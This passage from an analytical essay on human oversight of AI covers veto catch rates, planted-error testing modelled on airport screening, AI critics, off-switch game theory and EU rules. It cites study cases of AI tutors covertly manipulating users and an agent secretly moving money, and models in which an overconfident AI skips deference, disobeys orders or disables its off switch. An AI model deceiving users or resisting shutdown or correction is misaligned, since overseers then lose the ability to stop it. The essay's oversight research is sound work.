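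The 0.8 percent figure shows that such a policy could be practical, but not that people would catch the bad actions among those they reviewed. The figure also depends on Claude's judgments of what is irreversible, which can be wrong for the same reason as the agent's commands. Deleting a folder is reversible if a working backup exists, but both the agent and the system that classifies its actions may lack the information that the backup stopped working last month.

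Anthropic also examined each action separately, so the analysis could not detect harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder, make that folder public so that a test can read it, and then fail to delete it. Each step is easy to undo, so none would trigger a review, but nobody can take the records back once a stranger has downloaded them.

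## Giving overseers evidence and testing whether their vetoes work

An engineer who gets four requests a day has time to examine each one, but the time helps only if the engineer can see something that differs between good and bad commands. A clear explanation of a command's purpose doesn't distinguish them, because agents write clear explanations for both. A fact helps an overseer to the extent that it appears more often with wrong outputs than with correct ones. Several designs try to supply such facts.

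### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

The overseer can record a judgment of the case before seeing the AI's answer. Disagreement between the two is the warning sign. This order protects the overseer's judgment from anchoring, which Agudo and colleagues found to be worse when people saw the AI's assessment first.

Suppose again that an AI reads X-rays correctly 95 percent of the time, that a radiologist is right 90 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, they disagree on 140, and the AI is wrong in 45 of those. They agree on the other 860, and only 5 of those diagnoses are wrong. The radiologist's first judgment therefore separates a large group of cases in which the AI is almost always right from a small group in which it is wrong about a third of the time.

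The radiologist's first judgments identify 140 doubtful cases, but somebody still needs good evidence to settle them. She shouldn't veto them all, since that would reduce accuracy to her own 90 percent. The hospital could send them to a second radiologist who hasn't seen either answer. If this colleague is also right 90 percent of the time, whatever the others said, accuracy rises to 98.1 percent. But in Berger's data, such second opinions were right only 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 71 percent when it was right. At those rates, accuracy would be 94.4 percent, slightly lower than with the AI alone.

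It also finds few errors if people are much weaker than the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had about 420 people answer questions on science, long documents, searchable facts and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. Participants could use the internet and AI tools, but in this part of the study they didn't see the answers of the AI they were compared with. On a test set of 952 questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the most common human answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. Using the most common human answers instead of the AI's would have corrected an error on 8.9 percent of the questions and introduced one on about 28 percent.

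Two of the deception tests were more promising. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get something out of its user. People noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the AI rater noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links. Their mistakes barely overlapped, so an independent human judgment was much more useful there.

A first judgment takes about as long as doing the task without the AI. An organization that adopted AI to save that time will probably want them only for uncertain or high-stakes cases, or for a random sample that shows how often its overseers would have objected unprompted.

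### Evidence that doesn't come from the AI

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could check a faulty risk score against the county's own records, but a person overseeing an agent often has nothing to check its account against. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One person asked it for a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

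The researchers then built a new interface to make errors easier to find. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item opened the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve other people judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
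|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in the answer after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface improved accuracy by two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. With the new interface, people who missed an error felt surer that the answer was right.

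With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two interfaces. A larger study wouldn't fix the problem with the checklist, which the researchers wrote from the agent's own account. The new display made the agent's evidence easier to read but added none from other sources, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the overseer saw a green check mark.

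On the server, the approval window could show the file system's list of the folder's contents, the date of the last backup that somebody successfully restored, and the company's current preservation orders. The agent can't slant any of these, and each would look different for at least one kind of bad deletion.

Overseers also ask for information about where an AI tends to fail. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its strengths and weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline grades. These findings are participants'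 impressions rather than measurements of how many errors they caught, but they fit the earlier example of the technician who knew which scanner led the AI to make mistakes.

### A stated reason for each veto

An organization can require an overseer to write down why an output is wrong. This gives the overseer no new evidence, but it forces them to notice whether a fact supports their objection. A colleague can check "Tuesday's order from the lawyers covers this folder" in a minute, but can't do the same with "This looks risky."

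Recorded reasons also let an organization count, as Meehl suggested, how often people are right when they claim an exception. In the earlier example of a veto budget, the overseer made 30 good vetoes and 95 bad ones in 1,000 outputs. Suppose that 12 of the good ones and 3 of the bad ones cite a specific document or record, while the rest say only that the output looked unusual. If a good veto gains as much as a bad one loses, the first group produces a net gain of 9 and the second a net loss of 74. The organization could let vetoes that cite a document or record take effect at once and ask for a second opinion on the others.

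The closest evidence concerns approvals. In Grunde-McLaughlin's test of three earlier designs, participants had to explain each judgment. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, while others pointed to the mere presence of supporting evidence. But people also cited a reasonable process when they accepted correct answers, so this explanation did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The flowchart, which displayed the process most prominently, had the lowest catch rate, at 39 percent, and a checklist of requirements had the highest, at 65 percent. Each design came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty.

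Reasons can also mislead. The sales planners could explain almost any movement in a graph, so a fluent reason is weak evidence until it has been checked against results. If only vetoes need a reason, approving becomes easier than vetoing. That may help an overseer who blocks too much, but it will make one who already approves too much worse. Also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals would reduce this bias.

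### AI critics and second answers

A second AI can check the first one's output and point out possible errors. The overseer can then read a few specific objections instead of a long document, and concentrate on the flagged outputs. Anthropic's command classifier gives an idea of how much this could help. At the rates Anthropic reported, if 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the classifier would flag about 5 in 1,000, and about one in six of those would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would see dangerous ones often enough to stay alert, but would never see the 17 percent of dangerous actions that the classifier missed.

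A critic that objects too readily is much less useful. The AI overseers that judged restaurant recommendations rejected so many good ones that a person would learn little from their objections.

Xu and colleagues took 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short argument for each. In theory, seeing a rival answer should prompt people to compare the two instead of accepting the first. In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, and passed the rest to people.

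| | AI's own answer was right (46 questions) | AI's own answer was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without either kind of help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw the AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People who helped with the smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People adopted an AI suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. If refusals count as vetoes, d′ is about 0.5, close to the 0.4 in Berger's much larger collection. People also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

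The uncertainty ranges for the two gains overlap (6 to 29 points and −2 to 13), so the difference is less certain than it looks. The participants were also laypeople, and some of the questions were written to stump specialists. An expert might recognize a bad argument that these participants couldn't. Still, an overseer needs help most when the AI is wrong, and the two answers helped little in those cases.

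The smaller questions missed the deception they were meant to help detect. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. This was broken into 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments, all of which the AI answered confidently. Every final answer on the deception tests was wrong. A critic that selects what a person looks at can leave out the question the person was there to answer, so somebody has to tell it what kind of error to look for.

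Some of the deception cases support the use of critics. When the AI suggested that an assistant was acting maliciously, people who would otherwise have thought it harmless looked again and agreed. But the researchers found this pattern among cases they had grouped because the AI's suggestion had helped, so it can't show how often a false alarm would also have persuaded people.

### Outputs that a machine can check

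Some outputs don't need a person to find the error. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), too many for anyone to review by reading.

Nobody has to check the proof by hand, because a small program called a proof checker rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the result and the AI will have to try again. A sound checker has a catch rate of practically 100 percent for invalid proofs and a false-veto rate of zero for valid ones. Fatigue and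 persuasive explanations don't affect its decisions.

The person instead checks the statement that the AI has proved. According to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which throw unusual inputs at a program to see if it breaks, into precise claims. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that each of the 239 test programs exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee assumes that the computer behaves like the researchers' model of one.

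That is far more than testing can offer, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way. But an image library that never crashes could still decode photographs upside down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs have become easier to produce, the main difficulty is choosing the right property and the right model of the system. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but it follows from what a checker does. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the method but isn't reassured to hear that a system has been verified, because verified systems can have bugs.

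The difficulty of the remaining judgment depends on the statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a checked proof of the theorem that Claude wrote in September, which took 13 million lines. The theorem itself fits on one line, and any mathematician can tell whether that line is the right statement. Most statements about software are longer and less familiar, which makes them harder to judge.

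One way to reduce the work is to have a tool generate the statements by rule. The company Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the libraries, describes such a tool in *lf-lean*. It takes a program in one proof language and produces the condition that any faithful translation into another must satisfy. A person can then review the rule once instead of reviewing a separate condition for every program. But a mistake in the rule would affect every condition, and a faithful translation will reproduce any faults in the original.

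A program can run simpler checks of the same kind on a coding agent's commands. Before a deletion, it can follow every link in the folder and refuse the command if it would reach anything outside the logs. That would catch the "old logs" folder that leads to the live customer database, even if the engineer had never heard of such links. The program would still allow the agent to delete the files covered by the lawyers' order, unless somebody had put that folder on its list of protected folders.

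### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organization that adopts any of these designs still has to test whether its overseers now catch more errors. It can insert outputs it knows to be wrong among the real ones and count how many the overseers veto. The errors it happens to discover aren't a reliable measure, because they are mostly the ones somebody caught. The organization also has to keep any planted error that an overseer approves from taking effect, as the vendor did in the Claude Code experiment.

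If overseers veto 60 percent of the planted errors, the estimate of h is 0.6. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

where n is the number of planted errors. The margin is widest when h is one half, and then 96 planted errors give about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many. An overseer who reviews 200 outputs a day, of which 1 percent are fakes, would need 48 working days to see 96. Without fakes, an AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs would take about two years of working days to produce that many errors.

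An organization can estimate a catch rate sooner by pooling results from many overseers. When 1,053 testers were given one planted error each, their joint catch rate was 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points, but the results showed almost nothing about how well any one tester catches errors.

Planting fake errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and the organization adds a fake error to every hundredth, overseers meet an error about once in 90 outputs. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so overseers will probably catch more real errors while the planting continues. If the organization stops planting, the catch rate may fall, and nobody will be measuring it.

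### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have done this for more than two decades. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing threat image projection, in which a computer adds pictures of guns and other weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine shows whether the threat was fake, and it records every hit and miss.

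Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. With about 100 per screener, some 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance, as long as the average screener caught fewer than 90 percent of the fakes. That is enough for a first indication, but experts on testing recommend at least 80 percent for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80 percent took 214 fakes per screener on average. In the last six months of the study, reaching 90 percent would have taken 728, more than any screener had seen.

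The researchers checked the scores against covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better across 1,184 of these tests, and a score one standard deviation above average went with nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item. This is the best available evidence that performance on planted errors reflects skill at catching real ones.

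The scores also showed when attention slipped. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss center for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more fakes after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster. An organization that plants errors in its approval queue could track misses over time in the same way to set the length of reviewing shifts.

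Buser's results are less encouraging about the catch rate itself. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the fakes, so a screener who scores 90 percent on the fakes shouldn't be expected to catch 90 percent of real threats. The study couldn't measure false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle of shampoo, and the system kept only a total. It also didn't test whether projecting fakes makes screeners better at finding real weapons, which is one reason airports do it. Projecting fakes could even backfire if screeners meet threats only as fakes, because they may assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no fake.

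### Fakes that don't resemble real errors

Fakes may be easier to catch because some look unrealistic. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of them did, and some recognized fakes by these flaws. At Buser's airport, screeners also caught more fakes as the years went by. They may have become more skilled, or learned to recognize the 1,000 or so pictures in each machine.

An earlier study, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), recommends a large collection that represents the threats screeners are meant to find, such as guns, knives and bombs at an airport. An AI's errors change with every new version, so a collection of errors from an older version can be badly misleading. In the earlier example, an overseer caught 74 percent of an old version's errors, which were mostly obvious, but only 26 percent of a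 new version's, which were mostly subtle. A test that planted errors saved from the old version would still give a catch rate of 74 percent.

The remedy is to record results separately for each kind of error and weight them by how common each kind now is. To estimate how common each kind is, someone has to examine a random sample of the current version's approved outputs much more carefully than an overseer can. These audits measure the catch rate poorly because they find so few errors. If 40 errors remain among 9,700 approved outputs, auditors who check 500 will find about two. But they may discover a kind of error that nobody had thought to plant.

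Fakes based on real mistakes are better than invented ones. An organization can save outputs that turned out to be wrong, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue. It can then show fakes and real errors to people who aren't overseers and ask which are which. If they do much better than chance, overseers will learn to tell them apart too. Overseers will have more reason to learn this if the organization pays them for each fake caught, as Yin and colleagues suggest, because recognizing fakes would then earn them the most. Paying only for catches would also reward them for vetoing everything.

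A genuine exception like the lawyers' order is especially hard to plant. A fake command tests whether engineers can recognize a dangerous command. To test whether they use facts the agent doesn't have, the organization would have to plant such a fact too, for example with a practice order from the legal department about a practice folder. Engineers who received many practice orders might start to doubt real ones.

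### Finding out what happened to vetoed outputs

Planted errors don't measure f. Measuring it requires knowing whether the outputs that overseers blocked were really wrong, and blocking an output usually destroys that evidence. One solution is to plant outputs that the organization knows to be correct, including odd-looking ones such as the deletion of an abandoned folder named "do not delete". Buser describes a similar method in airport systems that show screeners whole prepared bags, some of which contain no threat, which reveals how often screeners raise a false alarm.

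The organization can also release a random sample of vetoed outputs where a mistake would do little harm, or run them on a copy of the system. Suppose overseers veto 300 of 10,000 outputs. The organization releases 100 of the 300, and 80 turn out to be fine. It can then estimate that about 240 of the vetoes were false and 60 were correct. If tests with planted errors show that overseers catch 60 percent of errors, the 60 correct vetoes mean there were about 100 errors. So p is about 1 percent, and f is 240 out of 9,900, or about 2.4 percent.

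At those rates, ignoring the cost of review, the veto does more good than harm only if a good veto gains more than four times as much as a false one loses. The estimate of f is quite precise, but given the sample size, the required ratio could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 7.

Random release also tests the fallback. Because chance decides which vetoes stand, the organization can compare outcomes after released outputs with outcomes after blocked ones. If blocking the deletions led to full disks and crashed websites, the comparison will include that damage, which a count of right and wrong commands would leave out.

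A court can't release defendants by lottery, and nobody should run a blocked command that might wipe a customer database. In such cases, an expert who doesn't know what the overseer decided can review a mixed sample of vetoed and approved outputs. Experts also make mistakes, so some of the overseer's apparent errors will be the expert's.

Somebody other than the overseers should run these tests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes the people who intervene on single outputs from a second layer of oversight, which reviews results over weeks and can retrain the system or redesign the work. It proposes judging both by how much harm they prevent. It also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A low catch rate on planted errors can be a sign that overseers are in this position.

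The two rates together also suggest what to fix. An overseer who catches 60 percent of errors and blocks 2.4 percent of correct outputs has a d′ of about 2.2, which is fairly good. With equal stakes and an error rate of 1 percent, this overseer's threshold is too low. A higher one would leave about 17 good vetoes and 7 false ones in 10,000 outputs, instead of 60 and 240. If the overseer had caught only 5 percent of the planted errors, with the same false-veto rate, d′ would be about 0.3 and no threshold would make the veto worth much. That overseer would need better evidence, such as a list of the folder's contents.

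## Reasons to keep a veto that does not raise accuracy

An organization may run all these tests and find that its overseers' vetoes do as much harm as good. If only accuracy mattered, it should remove the veto. But people also defend human vetoes because the AI may be pursuing the wrong goal, because somebody should answer for decisions that harm people, and because somebody should be able to shut down a system that keeps failing.

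### An AI that may have the wrong goal

Planted errors and audits depend on the organization knowing what a correct output is and having built the AI to produce one. But nobody can write down everything they want, so an AI has to work from an imperfect estimate of its users' wishes. A person who blocks an action gives the AI evidence about those wishes. If it can't get that evidence any other way, an AI that serves its users well should let them stop it.

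Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this argument into a model. An AI is considering an action that has value u to a person. The person knows u, but the AI knows only how likely each value is. It can act at once, which is worth E[u], the average of u. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer to the person, who permits an action of value u with probability π(u). Compared with the better of the other two options, deferring gains

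E[π(u)u] − max(E[u], 0)

A perfect judge permits every action with a positive u and stops every action with a negative u. No policy can beat that, so with such a judge the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks u could be either positive or negative. The AI then has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value obedience.

Suppose the value u of an action is +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9. If the person misjudges a share e of both good and bad actions, deferring is worth 0.9(1 − e) − 0.5e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below about 36 percent. If the probability of a bad action is only 0.01, the limit on e falls to about 5 percent.

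This is the earlier break-even condition with B = 5 and C = 1, except that the AI now does the calculation, so the same objection applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. As an AI improves, its overseer becomes more like the toddler, and the AI has less reason to defer.

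They also derive the gain for an AI whose beliefs about u form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ²·E[π′(u)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′(u) is how steeply the person's approval rises with u, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. As the AI becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and only the loss remains. An overconfident AI is therefore hard to correct. Designers could make the AI less certain than the evidence warrants, but in the model this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

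The guarantee for a perfect judge is also limited because it assumes that asking imposes no burden. In the example with a bad case of probability 0.01, a perfect judge adds only 0.05, so the AI shouldn't ask if the burden of a review is greater than that. The model also assumes that the person is the AI's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

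### Learning what people want from their orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders, each of which it may disobey. The paper proves that the best possible AI obeys every order only if the person never errs. If the person does err, an AI that sometimes disobeys gets better results, and its eventual advantage grows with the number of mistakes the person makes.

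The proof assumes that the AI's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations where ten features of an action mattered, an AI whose model lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. An AI whose model contained extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still did better than one that followed every order.

A coding agent's model of what the engineer wants might cover disk space and uptime but not legal duties. If the engineer blocks the deletion of logs that look useless, the agent will treat the order as a mistake because nothing in its model can explain it. This is Meehl's broken-leg case seen from the system's side. Obeying a veto matters most when, as here, it reflects a fact that the system's model leaves out.

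### When the overseer lacks information

The person in the off-switch game knows the value of the action, but an engineer who sees one line of a command often doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files from a computer that is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which. The AI has some deletion code that is equally likely to suit the old system or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

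| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. The person's best response is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the AI skips the veto half the time, even though the person reasons perfectly and the AI wants the same result.

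Giving the person more information can also lead the AI to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. Showing the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the AI now asks about one type of code instead of both. How often an AI asks for permission is therefore a poor measure of how well it is overseen.

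A request for approval can itself be useful evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors have detected a damaged shelf. Fetching an item quickly is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of it, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed. But if she knows that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she can infer the damage from the request and refuse. A veto can therefore be useful even to an overseer who cannot judge the output. This benefit is lost with a coding agent that asks about every command, because its requests don't indicate which commands are risky.

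### When the AI's own estimate is wrong

In all of these results, the AI uses its own beliefs about u to decide whether to defer. If those beliefs are wrong, it may refuse correction when it needs it. Suppose the bad case in the first example has a probability of 0.1, but the AI believes it is 0.01, and the person errs in 20 percent of cases. The AI calculates that deferring loses about 0.16 per action, so it goes ahead without asking, even though deferring would actually gain 0.22.

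The best reply to the toddler objection is that the AI shouldn't decide whether the veto applies. The case for ignoring a poor overseer depends on the AI's estimate of what people want, and the veto exists partly because that estimate may be wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much a shutdown that the AI can't refuse can matter. (CIRL is the theory of learning from people that underlies the off-switch game.) In its example, a programming error gives the AI the wrong goal in 10 percent of runs, and in half of those the AI causes a loss of 50. That averages to a loss of 2.5 per run, which the AI can't make up elsewhere because no run earns more than 2. An off switch doesn't help if the AI can ignore it, because its wrong goal gives it no reason to stop. With a shutdown that the AI can't refuse, the person can earn 0.9 on average.

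The person in this example only has to order the AI to take a safe path and shut it down if it takes the other one. An overseer who can't tell a good output from a bad one may still notice that the AI has disobeyed a plain instruction.

But a built-in shutdown fails if the AI can avoid the situations where people can use it. Carey shows that the losses then return, and that simple ways of rewarding the AI for shutting down create new problems. A large reward, for instance, makes even a correct AI shut down when it should be working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximizes a single reward cannot meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every situation of the kind the paper studies. The paper proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the reward for the task.

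Milli and colleagues suggest a test for a faulty model. The AI first obeys several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether each would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model allows. If the orders often fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the AI should keep obeying. In their simulations, this reduced the harm from missing features and caused no long-run loss when the model was complete. However, the test can only detect gaps that affect those first orders, and a preservation order may arrive years later.

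The possibility of a wrong goal doesn't justify reviewing every output. Suppose reviewing a million outputs costs as much as 10,000 correct outputs are worth. If the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a dangerous goal, and overseers would stop it half the time, the review is worthwhile only if the harm from that goal would exceed the value of 20 million correct outputs. An AI that runs a power grid might do that much harm, but one that reads invoices almost certainly wouldn't. The argument better supports a veto that people rarely use but that the AI cannot avoid.

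### Responsibility and the right to contest a decision

A person who loses a job or a loan because of an AI may want not only an accurate decision but also someone to explain it, listen to their objections and correct it if it was wrong. An AI can't accept blame or pay compensation, so a person or an institution has to answer for what it does. On this view, whoever answers for the decision must have the power to change it, even if their changes don't improve decisions on average.

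European law provides some of this protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

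An organization can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In guidelines finalized in 2018, European data protection authorities stated that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

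The EU AI Act places its duties on the organizations that build and use AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
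- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that organizations must give overseers enough training, authority and support.

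Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from August 2, 2028, to systems under Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, for which the original date was August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Annex I systems are AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

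### Oversight that protects the wrong party

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. A government can then defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. The check stops few errors, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable and distracts from whether the government should use it at all.

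Much of the evidence on overseers supports Green's premise. For instance, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for the share of errors overseers must catch, so a company could give them a manual and a stop button without finding out whether they notice errors.

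Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. A test with planted errors is one way to get evidence about the oversight. If the overseers fail the test, the agency could no longer cite them as a safeguard and would have to change or abandon the system.

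The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that overseers will be blamed for failures over which they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed operator error. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

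An engineer might approve a harmful command because the approval window hid the folder's contents. The log would show the engineer's name and the time of approval, but not what the window left out. Holding the overseer responsible is a good reason to keep a veto only if the overseer has enough information, time and authority to use it. Otherwise, the organization that designed the work should answer for the result.

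Keeping a person responsible for an AI's outputs doesn't require them to approve each one in advance, even if they are a capable overseer. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly. An overseer who catches 60 percent of errors and vetoes 10 percent of correct outputs would overturn 30 wrong refusals and 95 correct ones. Now suppose the overseer reviews only appeals, and that 35 of the wrongly refused people and 50 of the correctly refused people appeal. At the same rates, the overseer would overturn 21 wrong refusals and 5 correct ones. Every claimant can still appeal to a person who can change the decision, and may supply facts that neither the AI nor the overseer had.

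Appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal or can't manage the process. In this example, 15 wrongly refused people never appeal. Appeals also come too late for irreversible harms, so a person may need to approve a decision that risks such harm before it takes effect.

### Stopping the whole system

Article 14 lists overriding an output and stopping the system as separate abilities, and they require different evidence. To block one output, an overseer needs a reason to think that output is wrong. Halting the system requires showing that it fails so often, or so dangerously, that its good outputs don't justify keeping it running. A person who cannot judge any single output may still have excellent evidence of a pattern of failure.

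Suppose again that a correct output is worth +1 and a wrong one −5. An AI normally errs on 1 percent of outputs, but there is a 1 percent chance that an update has broken it and raised its error rate to 20 percent. On average, the working version gains 0.94 per output and the broken one loses 0.2, so stopping the AI is worthwhile once the probability that it is broken exceeds about 82 percent.

Tong analyzes how quickly a person can learn this from results alone, without understanding the AI's proposals. On average, the person needs between L/η and (L + M)/η results. L is the distance, in log odds, between the person's initial belief and the belief at which they would stop the AI. η is the average evidence from one result, and M is the most evidence one result can provide. In the example, if the update has broken the AI, L = 6.1, η = 0.43 and M = 3.0, so the person should reach the stopping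 point after about 14 to 21 results on average, of which three or four will be errors.

This takes so few outputs because the two error rates are far apart and someone soon learns how each output turned out. If the damage from a bad deletion takes a month to appear, the AI could make thousands more bad deletions before anyone sees the pattern. Learning from results also means letting some failures happen. That may be acceptable for misfiled invoices, but not if each failure wipes a customer database.

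A rise in vetoes can reveal sooner that an AI is broken, even if the individual vetoes do harm. The overseer with a catch rate of 60 percent and a false-veto rate of 10 percent would veto about 21 of 200 outputs from the working AI and about 40 of 200 from the broken one. Chance would very rarely produce such a large difference. To keep this warning and avoid the false vetoes, the organization could let the overseer flag outputs without blocking them, and investigate when flags become much more common.

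Overseers may flag more outputs because the AI has become worse or because they have become quicker to object. The less skilled bail judges detained more people after one shocking case, and overseers who have just read about a disaster may also object more. It would help to separate the two explanations if the organization mixed in outputs it knows to be correct. If overseers start flagging more of those too, their threshold has probably changed.

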